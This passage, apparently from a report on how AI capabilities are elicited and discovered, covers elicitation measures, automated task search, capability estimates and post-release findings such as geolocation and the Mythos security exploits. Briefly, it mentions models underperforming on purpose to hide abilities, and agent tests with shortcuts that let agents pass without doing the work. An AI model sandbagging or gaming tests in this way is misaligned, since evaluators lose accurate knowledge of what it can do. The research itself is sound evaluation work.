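A second approach measures how much the model learns from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity they call excess description length, or EDL:

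EDL = (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ) − n × L

Here lᵢ is the model's loss on the answer to example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose that two models each train on 1,000 examples and that their loss falls from 4 bits to 0.5. One of them reaches 0.5 after a single example. Its EDL is

4 + 999 × 0.5 − 1,000 × 0.5 = 3.5 bits

The other improves steadily throughout, so that its average loss along the way is 2.25 bits. Its EDL is

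1,000 × 2.25 − 1,000 × 0.5 = 1,750 bits

Testing the two models before and after training would give the same results for both, even though one needed 500 times as much information as the other. The measure, EDL, also does not count pure memorisation. If the answers in the examples were random, learning them would not help with new questions, and the EDL would be close to zero.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, applied this measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took far less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning often reveals abilities the model already had.

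Not every quick improvement reveals a complete ability. A model that adds well in base 10 may need only a little information to add much better in base 9, as GPT-4 did when its prompt included solved examples. Some people would say that it could already add in base 9, and others that it learned to do so from skills it already had. A low EDL shows that the model was close to having the ability, which is consistent with both descriptions. Some quick gains also come from learning the required answer format. At the other extreme, Codex's long training on code goes beyond what "elicitation" can reasonably mean.

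For someone who assesses risks, how much training a model needs before it shows an ability may matter more than whether the training is said to bring out the ability or teach it. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one requires more information. If an afternoon of fine-tuning on a few examples is enough, reporting that the model lacks the ability would be misleading.

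Evaluators can also test elicitation techniques on models whose abilities they already know. Felix Hofstätter and others did this in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using models with hidden abilities. Prompting recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked for the most resistant models. This is another reason to fine-tune a model before concluding that it lacks an ability, especially since a model might underperform on purpose.

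### Saying that a model cannot do something

A failed test supports a claim about a particular model under particular conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol did not get past the first level with the official harness, but it would have been wrong to conclude in July 2026 that it could not. ARC Prize now publishes the scores from both harnesses and labels each with its conditions. Romanou and colleagues similarly describe their results for GPT-5 as a lower bound, because they ran it with minimal reasoning.

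Such a claim should also state the number of attempts. If a model fails 200 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, someone else making 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers who want to rule out an ability therefore need to try considerably harder than the people they are worried about, or leave a margin for what those people may achieve.

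AI companies have tried to build such margins into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for dangerous-capability tests whenever effective training computation had grown fourfold. It set a sixfold safety buffer, so that testers would have warning well before a model reached the level of concern. But a margin in computation covers better elicitation only if somebody knows how much additional training computation would improve results as much as a better prompt or harness. The 2024 version also required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

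In August 2025, before releasing the gpt-oss models for anyone to download and modify, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that the model still did not reach the company's "High" level of capability. This result supports a much stronger claim than a low score from the unmodified model would have, but only for the methods OpenAI tried.

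Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. It said the safeguards were a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for them.

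## Using models to search for abilities

Even a benchmark with hundreds of contributors covers only tasks that somebody has thought of. In 2022 Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic showed that language models could write large numbers of test questions, which made new tests much quicker to produce. The researchers still chose which behaviours to test, but newer systems use a model to select those too.

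### From "Hello, world!" to 1,330 kinds of task

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a search in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the subject. The same model can play both parts. The system keeps an archive of tasks, which at the start contains only trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". It then goes through these steps thousands of times:

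1. The scientist receives one earlier task in full, summaries of several others, and an instruction to produce something "interestingly new". It writes a task family, a short program that contains two versions of a task, instructions for the subject and a method of scoring.
2. The system tries the program on the subject. The scientist sees the results and has up to five rounds in which to correct mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
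3. Software finds the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new family and rejects it if it adds too little.
4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning in writing before it answers. The program checks answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The subject passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.
5. The family and its result enter the archive, which supplies the examples for the next proposal.

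GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. Its 5,000 proposals yielded 1,330 new task families, which software sorted into 25 clusters such as music, legal texts and code. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each new family. GPT-4o passed all 41 families on legal texts but only 17 of the 31 on advanced mathematics.

In one surprisingly simple failure, GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12, even though it could write out the steps.

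Lu and colleagues highlight a logic puzzle about five neighbours with different houses, drinks and pets as a surprising success. They describe it as a new variant of "Einstein's riddle" with 17 clues, and say they could not find it online. However, the puzzle in their appendix has 15 clues and matches a famous version in print since 1962. If GPT-4o received that version, it may have remembered the answer. The riddle is therefore weaker evidence about the model's abilities than the wrong sum.

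The researchers also asked people with experience of language models to check a sample of the tasks. These reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with GPT-4o's automatic scoring, though it was slightly too generous. The scoring had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean complete agreement. F1 combines the share of GPT-4o's passes that people confirmed with the share of people's passes that GPT-4o also gave.

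Finding the surprising results was harder to automate. Participants found about 37% of the results surprising, which was too many for their ratings to be a useful filter. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising didn't match the researchers' views either, so the researchers picked the examples by hand. The search produces tasks easily, but someone still has to read them to find the important ones.

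### Maps, rewards and repeated failures

Lu and colleagues use novelty to guide their search, while Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, use a map. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as Taylor series and Markov chains, and write roughly 109 tasks for each capability. Software then placed the capabilities on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Their system tests a model on a few capabilities, estimates its scores on the others, and then tests the capability that should most reduce the overall uncertainty.

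The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes that nearby points have similar scores. In a common version, the correlation between two scores is

correlation = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between the two capabilities and l determines how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose that a model averages 70% and has scored 90% on linear equations. For a capability at distance l, the correlation is 0.61, so the prediction is 70 + 0.61 × 20, or about 82%. At three times that distance, the correlation is only 0.01 and the prediction stays at about 70%. The score on linear equations says almost nothing about this second capability, so testing it would be more informative.

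When Afkanpour and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's o3-mini, the system's predictions for untested capabilities improved as it tested more of the others. This could save a lot of money in a field with thousands of capabilities. But o4-mini wrote the whole list of capabilities in advance, so the system can't find an ability that isn't on it. The researchers plan to let later versions add capabilities during the search.

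Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train the questioner itself. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and the questioner learns by reinforcement learning to ask questions that a particular model gets wrong. Its reward for each question is

reward = a × (difference in meaning + rarity of opening) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

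Here V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't, C is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and a and b are fixed weights. Only a valid question that the model gets wrong can get a positive reward, and the reward is higher if the question is unusual. The rarity of the opening is 1 / (1 + the number of recorded questions with the same first two words). If nine recorded questions begin with "How many", the next one that does has a rarity of 0.1.

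On 1,000 photographs, a model with 3 billion parameters got 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrong, compared with 39.9% of those from the best method without reinforcement learning. The trained questioner tested 126 distinct skills, such as spotting damage. The same questioner without any training tested 109, the most among the other methods.

The model got the most questions wrong, 66.7%, when Jain and colleagues removed both rewards for variety. But the number of skills fell to 108, because the questioner had found a few types of question that produced wrong answers and kept repeating them.

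*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in agents. The search alternates between tasks of the kind it has tested least and "sibling" tasks, which check the explanation of an earlier failure. Suppose an agent adds up some figures but stops without saving the report. It may tend to stop once it has finished the calculation. A sibling task might require the agent to query a database and save the result in a different format. If the agent again stops before saving, that explanation becomes more plausible.

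The system started from 14 benchmark tasks and built 347 test environments for 22 combinations of models and harnesses. It collected 1,244 failures with explanations and produced 536 descriptions of shared errors, such as planning a necessary step without carrying it out. Two people checked the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the descriptions and correctly rejected 83% of similar ones that belonged to other failures.

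The sibling tasks show how little a single failure can prove. For 94 explanations, Huang and colleagues had at least three siblings to test:

| Did the same error happen again? | Explanations |
|---|---|
| In none of the siblings | 48 |
| In some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| In at least two-thirds | 20 |

About half of these failures may therefore have come from something specific to the original task. GPT-4o might also get the sum right with different numbers.

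A search for failures helps developers fix a product, but it is a poor way to find abilities nobody expected, because the questioner that Jain and colleagues trained gets no reward when a model does something unexpectedly well. The archive of Lu and colleagues is better for finding such abilities, since it records successes as well as failures.

### How much is still unfound?

After 5,000 proposals, GPT-4o still accepted about 20% of new ones as interestingly different. Lu and colleagues conclude that their search had not uncovered everything GPT-4o could do, but we can't tell from this whether it had found most of those abilities or only a small part of them.

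Biologists face the same problem when they count species in a forest. If most of the species they have seen turned up only once, there are probably many others that they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to calculate this in 1953, now called the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose that a model makes n independent proposals and that f₁ kinds of task appear exactly once among them. Then

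chance that the next proposal is a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If 5,000 proposals contain 250 kinds that appear only once, the chance is 250/5,000, or 5%.

This is because the proposals are independent, so a new proposal that arrives after 4,999 others is just like one picked at random from the 5,000. The picked proposal's kind is missing from the other 4,999 only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 250 of the 5,000.

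A 5% chance that the next proposal is a new kind does not mean that 5% of all kinds are still unfound. The chance would be 5% if there were 500 missing kinds that each come up once in 10,000 proposals, or 50,000 that each come up once in a million. The difference matters to someone worried about a rare but dangerous ability.

The estimate, like any count of tasks, also depends on how broadly one defines a kind. If each of the 25 clusters were one kind, f₁ would be zero, because the software only formed clusters with at least 16 families. The estimated chance of finding a new kind would then also be zero. If every change of wording made a new kind, the estimate would be close to 100%.

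The proposals in this search are also not independent, because the scientist is shown earlier tasks and told to produce something different. A fair estimate would need a separate set of proposals, all made from the same prompt.

### Counting the theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this family of methods to language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. Software checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases and counted different names for the same theorem as one. The researchers then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

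This requires more than f₁. Let f₂ be the number of theorems that appeared exactly twice, f₃ the number that appeared three times, and so on. The classical estimate of how many new ones will appear in t times as many further answers is

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Suppose that f₁ = 250, f₂ = 100 and f₃ = 50. If the number of new answers equals the number already collected, t is 1 and the first three terms are 250 − 100 + 50. If there are 100 times as many new answers, t is 100 and the terms are 25,000 − 1,000,000 + 50,000,000, so a small error in one of the counts would ruin the result. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of the formula, which stops after at most ten terms and gives the later ones much less weight. Statisticians developed an early form of this version in the 1970s to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

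These were some of the results:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. More of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely, which suggests that it had more left to name. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, because GPT-4o had more training data.

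To test the method, they hid between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were very close. However, the hidden part was at most three times as large as the data used to predict it, while the totals in the table are extrapolated 100 times as far as the data.

The totals are also hard to believe as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a far stronger model than the small Llama, yet its estimated total is less than a sixth as large. The requests were for up to 600,000 names in all, but Claude produced only 120 different theorems that passed the checks. It would surely recognise many others if asked about them one at a time. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in reply to this prompt, so a model that keeps naming the theorems of Pythagoras and Fermat gets a low total however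 much mathematics it knows.

Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, requests for more theorems at a time and more random sampling all raised the theorem counts, and they chose settings that drew out as many theorems as possible. They also accept that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. Proof techniques, for example, would be much harder to count because software cannot easily tell which ones a proof uses, and counting abilities would present the same difficulty.

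### Another scientist finds other tasks

Such an estimate describes what one scientist model tends to propose, which may be much less than the subject can do. Lu and colleagues showed how much the choice of scientist matters by replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in that role and keeping GPT-4o as the subject. The search then found 2,873 new families in 46 clusters, more than twice as many families as before. Many were about subjects such as quantum-inspired music and alien languages. GPT-4o had proposed 32 families about recipes and 41 about legal texts, but none of Claude's cluster names mentions cooking or law.

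Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the scientist explored similar tasks each time. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives a stable "signature" of the subject's capabilities. Given what happened with Claude, much of that signature probably reflects the scientist instead. A Good-Turing estimate from GPT-4o's proposals could have fallen close to zero while Claude was still finding hundreds of new tasks.

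A stronger questioner also finds more failures. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the same 8-billion-parameter model got 29.4% of the questions wrong when the questioner had 3 billion parameters and 39.0% when the questioner had 7 billion.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists, and Afkanpour and colleagues similarly suggest a panel of models to write and check tasks. This would help where the models tend to propose different kinds of tasks, as GPT-4o and Claude do. It would help less with tasks that none of them would propose, and models trained on similar text may well leave out some of the same ones. Every task in the search by Lu and colleagues was a single written question with a single reply, so the search could not have revealed an ability that takes hours of work to show. They hope to extend it to agents.

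### Answers the judge cannot check

The judge can also be unreliable. GPT-4o passed about the same share of answers whether people had rated the tasks easy or difficult. The share that people passed fell steeply as the tasks got harder, so GPT-4o was probably accepting many bad answers to difficult questions. But the participants had at most two minutes per task, which is too short to check a long piece of mathematics, so their verdicts on the hardest tasks aren't very reliable either.

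One of the successes in the paper illustrates the problem. GPT-4o had to write a mathematically sound model of life in a cave lit by glowing crystals. In its answer, the quantity of crystals x₁ changes at the rate

r₁x₁ − d₁x₁ = (r₁ − d₁)x₁

Unless r₁ and d₁ are equal, this is zero only when there are no crystals. Yet the answer lists four states of balance in which crystals are present. The answer may have passed because its format is right and its technical terms are in the right places.

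The judge also marks some correct answers as wrong. It failed GPT-4o for giving 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, although both are correct. Lu and colleagues say that such errors can arise when software extracts the answer incorrectly.

The researchers defend automatic judges on the grounds that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of a sudoku, and when a program can check the answer, the judge's ability doesn't matter. It is much less true of an invented language or a model of an imaginary cave. The researchers accept that tasks like these are extremely hard to score and call for better methods of oversight. Until those exist, we can be most confident that a search has found a new ability when a program can check the answers.

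### Broken tasks and near-duplicates

If the 92.2% validity rate holds for the whole archive, roughly 100 of the 1,330 families are unclear or invalid. Some faults are also easy to miss. In another of the surprising successes, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high from base to apex and also 5 units high in total, and Lu and colleagues present this as good spatial reasoning.

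Tests for agents go wrong more often because they have more parts. Huang and colleagues required that a reference solution pass every new test and that an agent that did nothing fail it. In 1,451 rounds of building, this check rejected 349 tests. GPT-5.6, which had built the tests, then reviewed the instructions and scoring program in a separate session and rejected another 638 that had passed the check. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Without this review, many of the "abilities" the search found could have been ways of cheating. Because the same model built and reviewed the tests, the review may have missed faults that this model tends to overlook.

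*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends the task generator of Lu and colleagues and filters its output more strictly. The scientist has to attempt its own task first, and the system later removes any task that none of the models under test could solve. This removes many broken tasks, but also valid ones that are too hard. A list of the models' current abilities is unaffected, since no model had passed those tasks, but a list of weaknesses loses its hardest entries. Later models that could solve the removed tasks are also never tested on them.

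Strict filters can also discard good tasks. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 generated mathematics tasks by hand. Their automatic check had accepted 159, only one of which had a wrong solution. It had rejected the other 21, 14 of them wrongly, partly because the software could not read answers that ran over several lines.

They also found that many tasks for the same capability were nearly alike, and that more variety in difficulty and subject would show more of what a model can do. A hundred similar problems about Taylor series measure one narrow skill precisely but add little to a list of the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which tasks were different enough to keep, so a stricter or more lenient standard would have changed the figure of 1,330.

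## What use after release has revealed

Lu and colleagues had a model propose 5,000 tasks for GPT-4o. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Most were probably ordinary requests, but the senders together know about far more subjects than any test team, and some have problems that nobody would think to put in a benchmark.

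### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and held back the full model, which had about 1.5 billion. It wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give society time to adapt. OpenAI released the full model eight months later. By then, according to the Stanford report on foundation models, testing had exposed some of GPT-2's capabilities and limitations, but by no means all.

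The Stanford researchers argued that this problem is general. The teams with the resources to build such models are, even together, too few and too alike to imagine every useful application or every probe that could show what a model can do. The researchers therefore wanted outsiders to examine models during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. If the developer chooses, testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

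Another drawback of starting with a smaller model is that it may lack the abilities that matter. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, rarely added three-digit numbers correctly.

A common objection is that discovery after release may come too late. If users find a harmful ability, other people can exploit it before the developer reacts, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In 2021 the Stanford researchers weighed the benefits of release against the harm from people who could use a model but not build one, because they expected powerful attackers to build their own anyway. They judged that the benefits outweighed harms such as spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests. That judgement depends on how much damage an unskilled person can do with the model.

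### Guessing where a photo was taken

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while they reason about it. Within about a week, TechSpot reported that users were giving o3 selfies and photos of restaurant menus and asking where they were taken. Users told the model to pretend it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations from Google Street View images. It was good enough at this to raise fears that people would use it to track down strangers.

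ChatGPT could often work out where a photo was taken before this ability attracted wide attention. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites tests by TechCrunch in which GPT-4o, an earlier model that could not reason about images as o3 does, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. GPT-4o had been available to millions of people for almost a year, but it took a new model and a game to make many of them notice the ability.

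It is unclear whether OpenAI had foreseen this use. The company had deliberately improved the models' visual reasoning and said it trained them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information. It had therefore considered the general danger, though perhaps not the specific case of holiday photos without landmarks.

In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Willison (2025) asked o3 to guess where one of his own photos was taken. He first had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because otherwise the model used information from his earlier conversations. Correct guesses posted by users who left memory on may also have drawn on earlier conversations.

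Two days later Willison described a more careful trial by Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player just below the game's top division. In five rounds, o3 narrowly beat him. It made the better guess in only two, but those guesses were close enough to give it the higher total. Patterson also put false coordinates in some image files. When he reminded o3 to read them, it replied that they were in suburban Bangkok, but that the picture showed coffee country in the Andes. This makes it unlikely that o3 was simply reading locations from the files. But five rounds against one player are far too few to estimate its accuracy.

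### Breaking into software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which help a model attack software as well as repair it.

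Anthropic's own staff made this discovery before any public release. The company was already watching for such an ability through regular tests of its models' hacking skills. But Mythos Preview did so well that most of these tests could no longer measure its skill. A model can also pass a test on known flaws by remembering them. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave Mythos Preview real programs and looked for flaws that nobody had reported.

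The researchers isolated each program from the internet and gave the model a short prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with the highest-rated. These copies read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote reports. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

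One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD compared the numbers that label two pieces of network data by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. The numbers were 32 bits long, so the sign came out wrong when they were about 2^31 apart. An attacker could therefore send a number that OpenBSD treated as both below one limit and above a higher one. This triggered a step that could not normally run, and the machine crashed.

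The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete one.

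Outsiders could not check most of the findings at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details secret. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, found that it was better at attacks than earlier models but could not reliably carry them out alone against well-defended networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks, so Mythos Preview's ability, though real, may not have been unique for long.

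Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. In 2021 the Stanford researchers had expected people without special resources to produce spam and fake reviews. Releasing a model openly to find out what it can do is much harder to justify when such people can use it to break into computers.

Anthropic chose a new form of staged release for its Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the preview only to selected technology and security companies and refused to release it publicly without safeguards. This gave the companies time to repair their software. Security teams can now apply for three levels of access through the programme, Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Later in 2026, Anthropic released its next model in two forms,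 Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Restricting a model in this way also reduces the number of people who might discover what it can do. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Mythos works best on software like that in its training data, such as major browsers, and that the makers of this software got early access. Mythos is probably least able to attack medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software by itself. But an attacker who knew one of these fields well could use it to probe systems that Anthropic's engineers lack the knowledge to audit. Defenders with the same knowledge could find weaknesses in those systems first if they had access to the model.

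### An attack the model called impossible

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in encryption software in April 2026 came from programmers' mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) instead described attacks on the mathematics behind encryption. Neither of the two main attacks threatens any system in use.

One example is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked on the problem together. The Anthropic researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave organisational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy considered exploiting a hidden symmetry in HAWK's structure but rejected the idea as unworkable, and another copy then made it work. For a small version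 of HAWK, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The other attack is on AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. It is still impractical, because it requires the encrypted forms of 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

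At first the model would not work on AES and wrote that improving on the known attacks was impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to think this and so do not try. The model then rewrote the instructions for its copies, telling them to look for new ideas. The researcher sent only a few more messages, mainly to keep the model from settling for easy results or switching to another cipher. The model had the central idea several days later.

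The researchers evidently thought the attempt worthwhile, so the ability was not a complete surprise. But according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. The company and academics built a benchmark for this kind of work, CryptanalysisBench, but as with GPT-3's programming, it came after the discovery. Anthropic announced it along with the attacks.

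The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. An ordinary user who received the AES attack would probably not have been able to tell it from nonsense, so some abilities may go unnoticed even when a model uses them to answer a user's request.

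### Sorting a million conversations

Companies' usage records also contain all the requests that nobody talks about. No team could read them all, and reading them would invade users' privacy, so companies have models sort them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built partly to find uses it had not anticipated:

1. A model summarises the task in each conversation and leaves out private details.
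2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and sorts the lists into groups.
3. A model reads examples from each group and gives it a title.
4. The system combines small groups into larger ones, so that an analyst can start with a broad subject and zoom in.

The sorting method in step 2, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the summaries so as to minimise

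sum over all summaries of (distance to the nearest centre)²

Clio then puts each summary in the group with the nearest centre. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, which makes it easier to find something unexpected. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

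Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI instead gave a model a fixed list of 24 categories, which they combined into seven topics. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced in them:

| Study | Sample | Categories | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude conversations | Formed from the data | Web and mobile app development, over 10% |
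| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | 24, fixed in advance | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24% |
| Anthropic | Continuous sample of Claude use, including April and May 2026 | Over 30 kinds of output | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |

These shares reflect the customers as much as the models. Only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the two products' users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now extends to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the programming tool Codex, so it probably understates technical uses.

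A new product can also change what people ask for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image model in April.

Clio found some uses that a benchmark designer might have missed, including running tabletop role-playing games and modelling traffic flow. It also exposed a network of accounts generating text to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke the rules. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, the company used Clio to look for problems because it thought foreseeing them all was impossible.

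### Wrong answers, rare requests and questions nobody asks

A record of a request does not show whether the answer was right. Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. By July 2025, users judged satisfied outnumbered those judged dissatisfied by more than four to one. But users can be satisfied with a wrong answer, as when a student thanks the model for a date without realizing it is incorrect.

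For the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) measured success by asking Claude about the transcripts, which has the same weakness as any automatic judge. The March edition, which builds on those measures, found that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Users may be learning to bring out Claude's abilities, or those who get poor results may stop using it.

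Rare uses are easy to miss. If one conversation in ten million reveals an ability, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including that conversation. Even if it did, Clio would normally discard the conversation, because Clio protects privacy by dropping groups with too few conversations or accounts. With a hypothetical minimum of ten conversations, a use would have to occur about once in 100,000 conversations for Clio to keep it. Anthropic's safety team can run Clio without this limit, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

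Fixed categories can hide a new use of a model, even a popular one. The craze for working out where photos were taken happened during the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, but their list has only one category for analysing an image, which would also include requests to read a receipt. A short sample can also miss seasonal uses. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The June edition, which used a continuous sample, found that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

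Usage records cannot show how a model would handle requests nobody has made. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined ChatGPT at the same time sent more messages per person over time. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". If they are right, the records at any moment leave out uses that the model could already support.

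For the June edition, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. They said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage records showed for their occupations. The records may be missing some abilities, but the survey mainly reached people who use AI a lot, and nobody checked whether AI could do the tasks they had in mind.

### The attempts nobody posts

Public anecdotes have a different bias, because people choose which results to share. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that people post and b the share of failures that they post. Then

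share of posts that show a success = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose a model locates 10% of photos correctly, and people post 20% of the successes but only 1% of the failures. Successes then make up 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.009), or 69%, of the posts. If the model were right half the time, they would make up 95%. The model would look impressive to readers in both cases. The bias reverses when a failure is funnier than a success, as when a model that can write software miscounts the letters in a word.

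Careful documentation removes some of these problems. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, because such stories usually circulate as informal anecdotes. They documented 16 for the first time and took the rest from interviews and publications, sometimes checking details with the researchers involved. In one account, the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a position where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some players thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

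These accounts are much better evidence than an anonymous screenshot. But Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often AI surprises its developers. Many also concern systems that learned by trial and error in games, and those systems' abilities may emerge differently from those of language models.

An anecdote is far more useful when its author also reports the failures. The run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. Their roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The total is the better estimate of what it would cost to repeat the search.

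Anthropic's account of the cryptographic attacks gives the cost of each success but not the number of ciphers on which the model made no progress. Other researchers can now run models on all the ciphers in CryptanalysisBench and count the failures as well.
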